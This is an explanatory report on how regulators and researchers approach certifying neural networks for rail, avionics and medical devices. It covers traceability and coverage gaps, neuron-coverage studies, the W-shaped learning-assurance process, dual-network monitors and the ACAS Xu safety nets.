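| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR |

CENELEC also lists approved combinations of techniques. For software architecture at SIL 3 or 4, one combination consists of defensive programming, diverse programming, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one further technique from a short list. If a developer uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept it and checks only that it was applied correctly. A developer who uses something else must justify the choice, and the assessor may reject it.

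From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier or the customer must appoint an assessor who is organisationally independent of the project team but may work for the supplier. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator, who agrees or refuses to release the software, must not report to the project manager.

### "Not recommended" at every safety level

In Table A.3, which covers software architecture, the row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" has a dash at Basic Integrity and NR (not recommended) at SIL 1 to SIL 4. A small network that recognises one type of signal gets the same grades as a large language model.

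A developer can still use machine learning at SIL 4 if the quality assurance plan, or a document it refers to, explains why. But the explanation would have to deal with four problems that CENELEC isn't confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development. The training data may be incomplete, testers can't tell how much of the trained software they have covered, nobody can easily confirm that it learned the right function, and tiny changes to an image can change the answer completely. CENELEC adds that no generally recognised good practice has emerged. So the developer would have to persuade an assessor without an approved combination of techniques or much precedent to cite.

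In April 2026, CENELEC circulated prA1, a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications* standard. It would leave all these grades unchanged and, according to its foreword, "does not introduce new technical requirements". The committee thought standards for AI in safety-critical rail software were still too immature to justify less restrictive rules. It mostly wanted to clear up misunderstandings, especially about AI in the tools engineers use to develop software. The draft clarifies that Table A.3 applies to functions that run on the railway, and not directly to support tools or the production of source code. It also describes generative AI for the first time and recommends that developers record the versions of any models their tools depend on.

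The draft keeps the four problems but drops a sentence from the 2023 edition's discussion of them, which said that only industries without rigorous software verification were putting AI components into their products. The deletion suggests a slight change of view. The consultation closed on 26 June 2026, and CENELEC forecasts publication in April 2027.

### What the French authority would want to know

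*Artificial intelligence* (2023), from France's railway safety authority, the Établissement Public de Sécurité Ferroviaire (EPSF), is an early attempt to set out what a convincing case for machine learning might contain. EPSF presents it as initial thoughts from an organisation with "no expertise in the field of machine learning".

EPSF authorises whole vehicles or whole fixed installations, not a neural network on its own, so the applicant has to show that the complete system is safe. European rules let the applicant show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in the same conditions, or assessing the risk explicitly. Machine learning in rail has no such codes and usually no similar system to compare with, which leaves explicit assessment. A medical-device company, by contrast, can often cite an earlier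 AI device in a 510(k) submission.

Explicit assessment uses numerical targets like those in avionics. The European target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would be critical. An applicant may use a less demanding target if it can show that the railway would stay as safe as it is now.

EPSF uses an imagined driverless train to show which of the network's errors would affect safety. The network uses a camera to check for obstacles and reports a person, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or a clear track. The train brakes hard for a person, animal, tree or rock, so confusing one of these with another makes no difference. It carries on if the track is reported clear, but speeds up to the permitted maximum if smoke is reported, because stopping beside a fire could be worse. The safety case therefore depends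 much more on how accurately the network recognises a clear track and smoke than on its overall accuracy.

EPSF sets four conditions for authorising systems of this kind:

- The applicant must demonstrate an accuracy level for each output, within a stated scope of use that covers things like speed, daylight and weather. An answer that arrives too late counts as inaccurate.
- Somebody must monitor whether that accuracy holds over time, since cameras age and railways install new types of signal.
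- Investigators must be able to reproduce what the network did before an accident. For now, EPSF takes this to mean freezing the weights before the system enters service and recording its inputs in a "black box".
- Operators and investigators must have the skills and tools to question the network's outputs.

The first condition is the hardest, and EPSF leaves much of it open, including how an applicant could show that the training images represent the real railway and how many tests would be enough for the safety target. It covers in detail only networks that supply information, and puts off the case of a network that makes the safety decision itself.

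EPSF doesn't seem to have replaced these conditions since. EPSF (2026) mentions a 2025 trial of whether AI could interpret the European rules on signalling, but this didn't concern authorising trains. A newer proposal comes from a study that the French engineering company CLEARSY carried out for the International Union of Railways, presented in July 2025. In CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, a network produces an answer, such as that the track is clear, and a separate controller checks it against safety rules about the track's geometry. Only the controller then has to meet the standard. That would avoid most of EPSF's questions, provided the controller can catch every dangerous mistake. Geometry checks could reveal that the network has traced the rails wrongly, but it's less obvious how they would reveal a person it had failed to detect.

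### The three sectors compared

The table uses US practice for medical devices and European practice for rail.

| | Avionics | Medical devices | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The aviation authority | The FDA | An independent assessor for the software, then a safety authority for the whole vehicle or installation |
| How closed the specification must be | From level C, all code must trace to requirements | Defined intended use and written software requirements; detailed design of each unit only for class C | Requirements broken down to components; traceability mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 |
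| Structural coverage | Statement at level C, decision at B, MC/DC at A | No fixed measure | Statement highly recommended from SIL 1; at SIL 3 and 4, usually branch coverage plus another measure, or path coverage |
| Field or clinical data | Count for little, mainly as service history for existing software | Can be central, and premarket approval requires clinical evidence | Can support a comparison with a similar system already in service |
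| Changes | The developer analyses the change and repeats the affected assurance work | New submission for significant changes, unless a change control plan covers them | Impact analysis, mandatory at SIL 3 and 4; the full standard applies to major modifications |

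## Why does a trained network break traceability and coverage?

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) points out that a neural network with fixed weights, run by deterministic code, always gives the same output for the same input. People sometimes object to neural networks in aircraft because they are "probabilistic", but this is a mistake if they mean that such a network could give different answers for the same camera image. The probabilities describe how often its answers are right across many images.

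Engineers do have to fix the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can matter. A processor that keeps about 16 digits gets 0 for 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, which may finish in a different order on each run. Software that fixes the order and the rounding removes this variation. (Chatbots usually also pick their words partly at random, but developers can switch that off.)

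Engineers can also follow DO-178C to write and verify the code that runs a network. Gariel and colleagues expect traditional methods to cover the code's speed, delays and risk of crashing. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) went through the DO-178C objectives for a network that reads airport signs and saw no significant difference from ordinary software in generating the source code. But this code contains almost nothing about the job the network does.

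### A reverser network with ten numbers

Suppose a developer trains a network to control the thrust reverser instead of writing `A and (B or C)`. Nobody would do this, but the network is small enough to check by hand. As before, A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, and B and C mean that the left and right legs carry weight. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. An output of 1 opens the reverser.

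The network has two layers. In the first, each of two neurons multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer multiplies the two results by weights of its own and adds them up. The code is a pair of loops:

```
Output := 0.0;
for J in 1 .. 2 loop
   Sum := Bias (J);
   for I in 1 .. 3 loop
      Sum := Sum + Weight (J, I) * Input (I);
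   end loop;
   Output := Output + Out_Weight (J) * Float'Max (0.0, Sum);
end loop;
```

Suppose training produces these values:

- First neuron: max(0, 2A + B + C − 2)
- Second neuron: max(0, 2A + B + C − 3)
- Output: the first neuron minus the second

If the pilot has selected reverse thrust and only the left leg carries weight, 2A + B + C is 3. The neurons give 1 and 0, so the output is 1 and the reverser opens. The network gives the correct output for all eight combinations of inputs.

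We now change the two biases from −2 and −3 to −1 and −2 and leave everything else the same. The table uses the same eight test numbers as before.

| Test | A | B | C | Correct output | Output with biases −2 and −3 | Output with biases −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

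The altered network computes "A or (B and C)". It opens the reverser in flight if the pilot selects reverse thrust, and during the take-off run even if the pilot hasn't selected it.

Structural coverage does not reveal this. Test 2 alone executes every line. The only decisions in the code are whether each loop has finished, and each loop both continues and ends during a single run, so decision coverage and MC/DC are complete too. This is true for both sets of biases, and would be true even if every weight were zero. Writing the maximum as an "if" would add a decision, but tests 2 and 6 would still give full coverage of either network, and both networks pass them. The altered network therefore has full level A coverage and no failed tests, despite a fault that could destroy the aircraft.

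For the original line of Ada, an engineer who ran only tests 2 and 6 would not have achieved MC/DC and would have had to add more tests, including test 4, which exposes the fault. With the network, an engineer who writes good tests from the requirement will still include test 4, but measuring coverage no longer reveals when someone has left it out. Running all eight tests is easy here, but testing every possible image is infeasible, since even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with nearly 1,900 digits.

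Real networks behave like the toy example. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that a single test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues measured code coverage on 15 networks that recognised digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of the code in all 15.

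### Numbers that no requirement explains

Traceability fails for a related reason. The reverser network has the same high-level requirement as before, and its code could have good low-level requirements, such as "multiply each input by its weight". But there is no obvious requirement that the −2 would trace to.

Ordinary programs also store numbers. The reverser software ignores weight signals shorter than a tenth of a second, and a reviewer can check that stored value against the requirement that sets it. No requirement sets the network's −2, and the number has no fixed meaning. A developer could double all the first neuron's weights and its bias, halve the weight on its result, and get exactly the same behaviour from different numbers. A patient engineer can still work out what ten numbers do together, but not what ten million do.

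Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this gap comes from the kind of task networks are used for. If engineers could break "find the pedestrian" into steps precise enough to code, they could write the code themselves. They use a network because attempts to do this have failed, as they did for decades in computer vision. Aravantinos and Diehl add that training produces weights, which are values in memory, and leaves the code unchanged.

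Tracing normally exposes missing functions and unintended ones, but it exposes neither in a trained network. If a programmer forgets the right landing-gear leg, the requirement for it has no code to link to. If a runway-finding network has learned nothing about snow, no link is missing, because the requirement to work in snow only ever linked to the network as a whole. In the reverser code, the forgotten maintenance switch was an unintended function, visible as a term that traced to no requirement. If every runway in the training images had a road beside it and the network learned to look for the road, that behavior would be spread over many weights. No individual weight traces to a requirement, so the lack of a link would not reveal the problem.

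Dmitriev and colleagues instead treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Low-level requirements only have to be detailed enough to code from, and a full list of weights is. The code then follows directly from the weights. Of the 23 objectives they analysed for a level C system, they met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the network model instead of the finished code.

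Dmitriev and colleagues couldn't meet the remaining five objectives in the ordinary way. These include tracing the low-level requirements to the high-level ones, identifying derived requirements, and statement coverage, which they considered uninformative for a network. A network may well pick up derived requirements during training, but nobody knows what they are, so nobody can report them to the safety engineers. They justified these objectives by running two dissimilar networks side by side and blocking the output when the two disagree. That may be a reasonable safety argument, but it is about the surrounding system. Calling the weights low-level requirements makes it easy to check the code against them, but leaves testing as the only way to check that the weights meet the high-level requirements.

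Aravantinos and Diehl would replace the missing requirements with whatever determines the weights: the training data, the network's layout and the training settings. Engineers would describe the operating conditions in detail, using terms such as "roundabout" or "one-way street", and trace each training image to one of them. They would also record why each new version of the network was better than the last. Reviewers could read these records, but an anonymous referee, whose report Aravantinos and Diehl published with their paper, objected that links from requirements to data don't provide any confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements. The objection seems right, and any approach based on learning assurance also needs evidence about the trained network itself.

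### What the standards committees concluded in 2021

Aviation's standards writers reached a similar conclusion. Two committees, G-34 at SAE International and WG-114 at its European counterpart EUROCAE, began working together in 2019 on a standard for AI in aircraft and air traffic control. They first reviewed whether machine learning was compatible with existing standards. They published their concerns in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page report numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE.

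Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, list six main concerns. Existing standards don't deal with specifications made of data, and data-driven development disrupts the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and representing a design. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional verification has trouble predicting or detecting. Designers and users may be unable to explain what the system does. The conventional equipment around a network also has to allow for uncertainty in the network's outputs.

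SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later summary by the committees, contrasts conventional software with machine learning. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concludes that traditional development assurance isn't sufficient on its own. That leaves room for certifying a network with additional evidence. Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns, but the standard meant to address them is late. In August 2025, the committees were aiming to publish it in June 2026. By that June, the plan was to publish it at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a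 project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Tests could perhaps be required to cover the network if covering the code is too easy. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above some threshold in at least one test. This is harder to achieve than code coverage. The ten inputs that covered all the code never activated more than 34% of the neurons, and they activated at most 1.5% in networks for recognising photographs. Even a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three small digit-reading networks. Other researchers soon devised stricter measures, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted the idea behind MC/DC to neurons.

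The reverser network shows why this may not help. Test 1, in which all three inputs are true, makes both neurons positive under either set of biases. With a threshold of zero, this one test achieves full neuron coverage, and the faulty network passes it. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activity counts as 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

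They also ran one of the largest experiments on whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. They modified two standard methods for making these examples so that the altered inputs also activated more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that classified pictures or steered a car. They compared each set's neuron coverage with how often the network got its images wrong. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

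This experiment counted successful attacks as faults, although an aircraft's camera is more likely to encounter fog than an attacker. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which used only natural images, also found no strong correlation between faults and the coverage measures it examined. Some earlier results had seemed to support coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues suspected that those tests found faults because their makers had searched for adversarial examples, not because coverage was high.

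Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on tests with different levels of coverage and found that more coverage did not reliably make a better network. They suggest this is because activating a new neuron may not exercise new functionality the way reaching a new statement in a program does. The network's behavior may depend on the pattern across all its neurons.

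Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, rewarded coverage during training. On one set of small photographs, a standard attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 13%. Training for coverage raised that to 28%, but training on the attack raised it to 71%.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. The measures were better at showing how varied a set of tests was, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 cases on one measure of variety and 30 of 33 on another, so they may help identify repetitive test sets.

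Harel-Canada and colleagues note that ordinary code coverage may not correlate with fault detection either. Code coverage is still useful under DO-178C because an engineer who finds an unexecuted line can look up its requirement, then write a test or delete the line. An inactive neuron has no requirement to look up, so an engineer couldn't do the same even if neuron coverage predicted faults well.

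### Could interpretability supply the missing links?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. If it succeeded completely, it might restore traceability. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that DO-178C lets developers produce their documents in any order, as long as the final set is coherent. In principle, engineers could train a network first, find out what each part does, write that down as low-level requirements and have the safety engineers review them.

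The older tools fall far short of providing traceability. A heatmap, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. It might usefully show that a runway detector was responding to the road beside the runway, but it gives no rule that a reviewer could compare with a requirement.

Newer methods can trace some of the steps between a model's input and its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that represented Texas and promoted the answer "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

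But this traces only one answer, and certification needs an account of the whole network. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute, and studied that substitute even though it doesn't reproduce all of the model's computation. Because of these limits, the method can find an unintended mechanism, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

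Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark, they could isolate a small circuit and explain its parts. That is much closer to what a DO-178C reviewer would want. But they had not managed to keep networks this readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and explaining the circuit for one task leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

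The approach looks more promising for a small network that performs a single avionics function than for a chatbot, because the small network might fit within that limit. Regulators aren't waiting for the approach to be ready. In its guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA asks developers for enough explanation to justify a model's behaviour, and expects additional safety measures where they can't fully understand its logic.

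## How are narrow networks being certified instead?

Aviation regulators plan to accept learning assurance where engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements. Learning assurance is evidence about the data, the training and how well the network handles inputs it wasn't trained on. EASA worked out the main steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, in two projects between 2019 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a W-shaped process.

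Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. The W is two Vs side by side. The first ends with a trained network that has passed its tests on the developer's own machines. In the second, engineers move that network to the aircraft's computer and test it again.

### From operating conditions to a frozen network

Suppose a company wants to certify a network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft approaches. System engineers start with requirements, as they would for any avionics. One requirement might be that the network locates the runway's corners to within a specified error in 99% of images.

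The engineers also define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network should work. Here it might be paved runways in daylight, from three kilometres out, with visibility of at least five kilometres. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA makes these definitions central to learning assurance but gives developers little guidance on writing them.

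The domain determines what data the company needs. If it includes wet runways at dusk, the images must include them. EASA wants evidence that the data covers the domain without gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into cells and checking how much data falls into each one. Three parameters, such as distance, height and the angle of the sun, each divided into ten ranges, produce 1,000 cells. Ten parameters produce 10 billion, far more than anyone could fill with photographs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a significant engineering hurdle.

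The company splits its images into three sets, one for training, one for comparing versions of the network and one for the final test. Before training, it decides which designs to try, how to measure them and how to choose between them. It then trains and compares versions until it has chosen one.

The company should run the final test only on the version it selects, using images that played no part in training or selection. If it tried fifty versions on the test images and kept the best, some of that version's score would be luck. The test is meant to measure generalisation, which means performance on new inputs. Suppose the network fails on 100 of 10,000 test images chosen at random from the domain. The company can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.2%, as long as real approaches have the same mix of conditions as the sample.

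EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. Statistical learning theory can provide such limits, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA considers them typically too loose for large networks. Most of the evidence about performance on new inputs therefore has to come from the test set.

Engineers also test robustness by checking whether small changes to the images, such as added noise or different brightness, produce large errors. They report the failures to the safety engineers. Because these tests examine the trained network itself, they partly answer the objection that tracing requirements to data provides no evidence about the network.

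The company now freezes the weights and starts on the second V. The network on the aircraft is rarely identical to the one in the laboratory. To save memory, engineers might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which changes most of the weights slightly. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the aircraft. Engineers therefore measure accuracy again on the aircraft's hardware, along with running time and memory use. An independent check then establishes that the data matched the requirements and that the company used the data correctly throughout. Finally, system engineers verify the whole system against its original requirements.

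The company has to show that its test images resemble the approaches the aircraft will actually fly, rather than explain what any particular weight does. A mistake in defining the domain can therefore undermine every later step.

### A draft standard that stops at level C

The SAE International and EUROCAE committees are turning this kind of process into an industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a chip design for running networks, says that EASA is likely to recognise the standard as a means of compliance with its future rules. The standard relies on DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware wherever they still work.

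The new part applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. The developer treats these as a single unit for assurance. In the runway example, the constituent would include the code that crops and scales the camera image, because a scaling error could make the answer wrong just as bad weights could. Conventional standards cover the rest of the system.

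The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to DAL C, the level for failures that significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people. Developers have to assess the hazards first, and if the assessment calls for level A or B, they can't use the standard. The committees describe the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. A system that finds the runway only to give the pilot a cross-check might qualify, but one that lands an airliner by itself would not.

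According to the committees, a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. But they also say that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. A runway finder that fails on 1% of images could therefore count as correct if it is required to succeed on 99%, and the rest of the aircraft has to be able to tolerate those failures. This is a large change from the thrust reverser, whose requirement allowed no wrong answers.

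The standard has also taken a long time. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind, but lists it among those still in development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with publication due on 31 December. Worked examples and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027.

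### What EASA has proposed

EASA is writing the rules that such a standard would help companies meet. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It was written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The definitions in the table come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press.

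| Level | Role of the AI | Covered by NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assists people | Yes |
| 1B | Helps people make decisions | Yes |
| 2A | Cooperates with people | Yes |
| 2B | Collaborates with people | Yes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | No |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | No |

These levels are separate from the DALs, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system could still be dangerous if pilots rely on wrong advice from it. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be. Safety-related systems are not allowed to learn while in service. Companies must instead retrain them offline, introduce the new version through a controlled change, and monitor performance in operation.

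The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, a slightly broader range than the first issue of ED-324 covers. In unsupervised learning, a model looks for patterns in data without labelled answers. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI for later.

The public comment period on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026. Six months later, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, it has extended its non-binding concept paper to Level 3 systems.

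The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that "black boxes" whose decision-making nobody can follow are unsuitable. Taken strictly, the second point would rule out most networks that could pass the W-shaped process, because that process relies on testing when nobody can follow a network's individual steps. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect any Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035.

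### Two networks that have to agree

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to get as far as they could with the existing standards. Their runway sign classifier uses a camera on an aircraft's nose to read airport signs during taxiing. They considered three versions. The first only shows the signs to the pilot, who is still looking out of the window, so it needs level D. The second can sound a warning or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, so it needs level C. The third would support fully autonomous taxiing and need level A or B.

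The case for certifying a network at level D was fairly easy to make. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) observe in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at this level. The two main problems with networks therefore don't arise, and a developer can meet every level D objective by testing a frozen network against ordinary written requirements.

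Those objectives apply at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues avoided them with an established aviation technique, in which two independent and dissimilar components do the same job. If one mistake is unlikely to affect both, each component may only have to meet a lower level than the whole system. Their complete system is level C, but each network only has to meet level D.

The two networks differ in several ways:

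| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely locations |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | The FlightGear flight simulator | The X-Plane flight simulator |

Different people built them, and the requirements also call for different hardware and separate verification teams.

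The written data requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, plus three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, its height and its sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, all within 16 metres of a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the conditions it satisfied, so that a reviewer could see which requirements had few images. But a dataset can have many images of snow and many taken at dusk without having any of snow at dusk.

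A monitor, written as ordinary software, compares the two answers. It passes on the first network's answer only if both networks classify the sign the same way and draw roughly the same box around it. To compare the boxes, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The result must be at least 0.32, which is quite lenient, because two boxes of equal size that share only half their area score one third and are accepted.

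The researchers chose 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. They didn't derive it from a limit on undetected errors, the number a safety engineer would most want. The second network was always right when it reported a sign in its test images, but this doesn't show how many signs it missed or how often both networks would be wrong at once.

The argument depends on how often the two networks fail together. If each misreads one sign in 100 and their errors are independent, both will misread the same sign about once in 10,000 times, and the monitor will catch some of those cases because the networks give different wrong answers. If both misread the same signs in the same way, the monitor catches nothing and the error rate is still one in 100. Using different designs and different images should make shared errors less common, but both networks were trained on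 simulated airports, so anything both simulators leave out could cause both to fail.

The sign classifier is a case study, not an approved product. It reaches level C because the stakes are moderate and signs have definite meanings that a simple program can compare. By the same argument, adding a second network wouldn't be enough for level A, since each network would then need a level at which the traceability and coverage objectives apply. Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous version for future work.

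### A network that compresses a known table

Collision avoidance offers a much stronger form of evidence. ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family designed for drones, looks up its advice in a precomputed table. The inputs include the other aircraft's distance and direction, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice. The output is one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB, so researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

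These networks became a popular test for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early versions. But most of this work checked one piece of advice at a time. In flight, each turn changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still lead to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's movement together and found that the early networks were not safe.

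In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) instead treated the table itself as the specification. They divided the possible situations into boxes, with entries from the table at the corners. One box might contain every situation in which the other aircraft is within a small range of distances, directions and headings. If the table's advice is "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at others, the network passes only if it can't give any other advice anywhere in the box. In 87% of boxes the advice is the same at every corner, so the network has to give that advice throughout the box.

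A fast verification tool checked the boxes first, in about 15 minutes. It can prove that a box is safe, but otherwise its result is inconclusive. Slower provers then spent two to three days on the remaining boxes. Wherever the network failed, Damour and colleagues kept the original table entries, which they called a safety net. In flight, a simple program uses the table if the current situation falls in one of the failed boxes, and the network if it doesn't.

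This gives a guarantee for every situation inside the boxes, including those between the table's entries. But the researchers simplified the problem by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and assuming they were already at the same height. That left 304,000 boxes, whereas the full problem has about 37 billion.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have since built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point in the tables, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored a correction wherever the answer was wrong.

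| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The network was trained and tested on the same data. This makes sense here because the table lists every input that matters, so the network never has to generalise, but it would normally make the results worthless. The network memorises as much of the table as it can and the corrections fix the remaining errors, so the combined system agrees with the table at every point. Even a bad network would pass, since it would only need more corrections.

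However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft are almost never exactly on one. The system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. The exhaustive check does not show whether this rounding is safe, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the spaces between points to future work.

The memory savings are also less impressive than they look, because Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the 4 GiB table for the real one. The simplified turning system needs only the final advice at each point, so a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the networks and corrections together. For climbs and descents, a plain list would take about 35 MiB and the safety net takes 223 MiB, though the researchers estimate that more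 efficient storage could reduce the safety net to about 20 MiB. They expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger, because each part of the table would have about 1.2 billion points for turns and about 130 million for climbs and descents.

The method is still the most convincing aviation example of certifying a network, because it can meet a requirement that allows no wrong answers at the points it checks. This is possible only because somebody had already computed a table with the right answer for every point. The runway finder has no such table, and a company that had one would need a network only to save space. The method also can't show that the table gives good advice, so validation needs separate evidence.

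### Medical devices with a reference answer

The aviation examples are research projects, so the FDA's list of about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices is the best evidence that narrow networks can get through an existing approval system in large numbers. Most of these devices have no complete table of right answers to check against, and few use a second network to detect disagreements. They pass because reviewers can measure how well they perform their intended task.

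Three features make this possible for a typical device. It has one task, such as finding possible bleeding in a brain scan, so the manufacturer knows which patients and scans to include in the test. Its type of output is fixed in advance, such as a yes or no, a measurement in millimetres or an outline drawn around a tumour. Each test case has a reference answer from another source, such as a panel of radiologists, a biopsy or the patient's later diagnosis.

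Together, these features let testers answer a question about safety by counting. In the brain-scan example, every scan falls into one of four groups, depending on whether there is a bleed and whether the network flags it. An outline is slightly harder to score, but testers can measure how much it overlaps with an expert's outline, much as the monitor in the sign classifier compares two boxes.

The reference answer doesn't have to be perfect, but the test result can't be much more reliable than the reference. Radiologists sometimes disagree about a faint bleed. If the panel misses one and the network finds it, the network's correct finding counts as a false alarm. A biopsy is usually more reliable, but doctors only take one when they suspect disease, so a test based on biopsies may leave out the patients whose disease nobody noticed.

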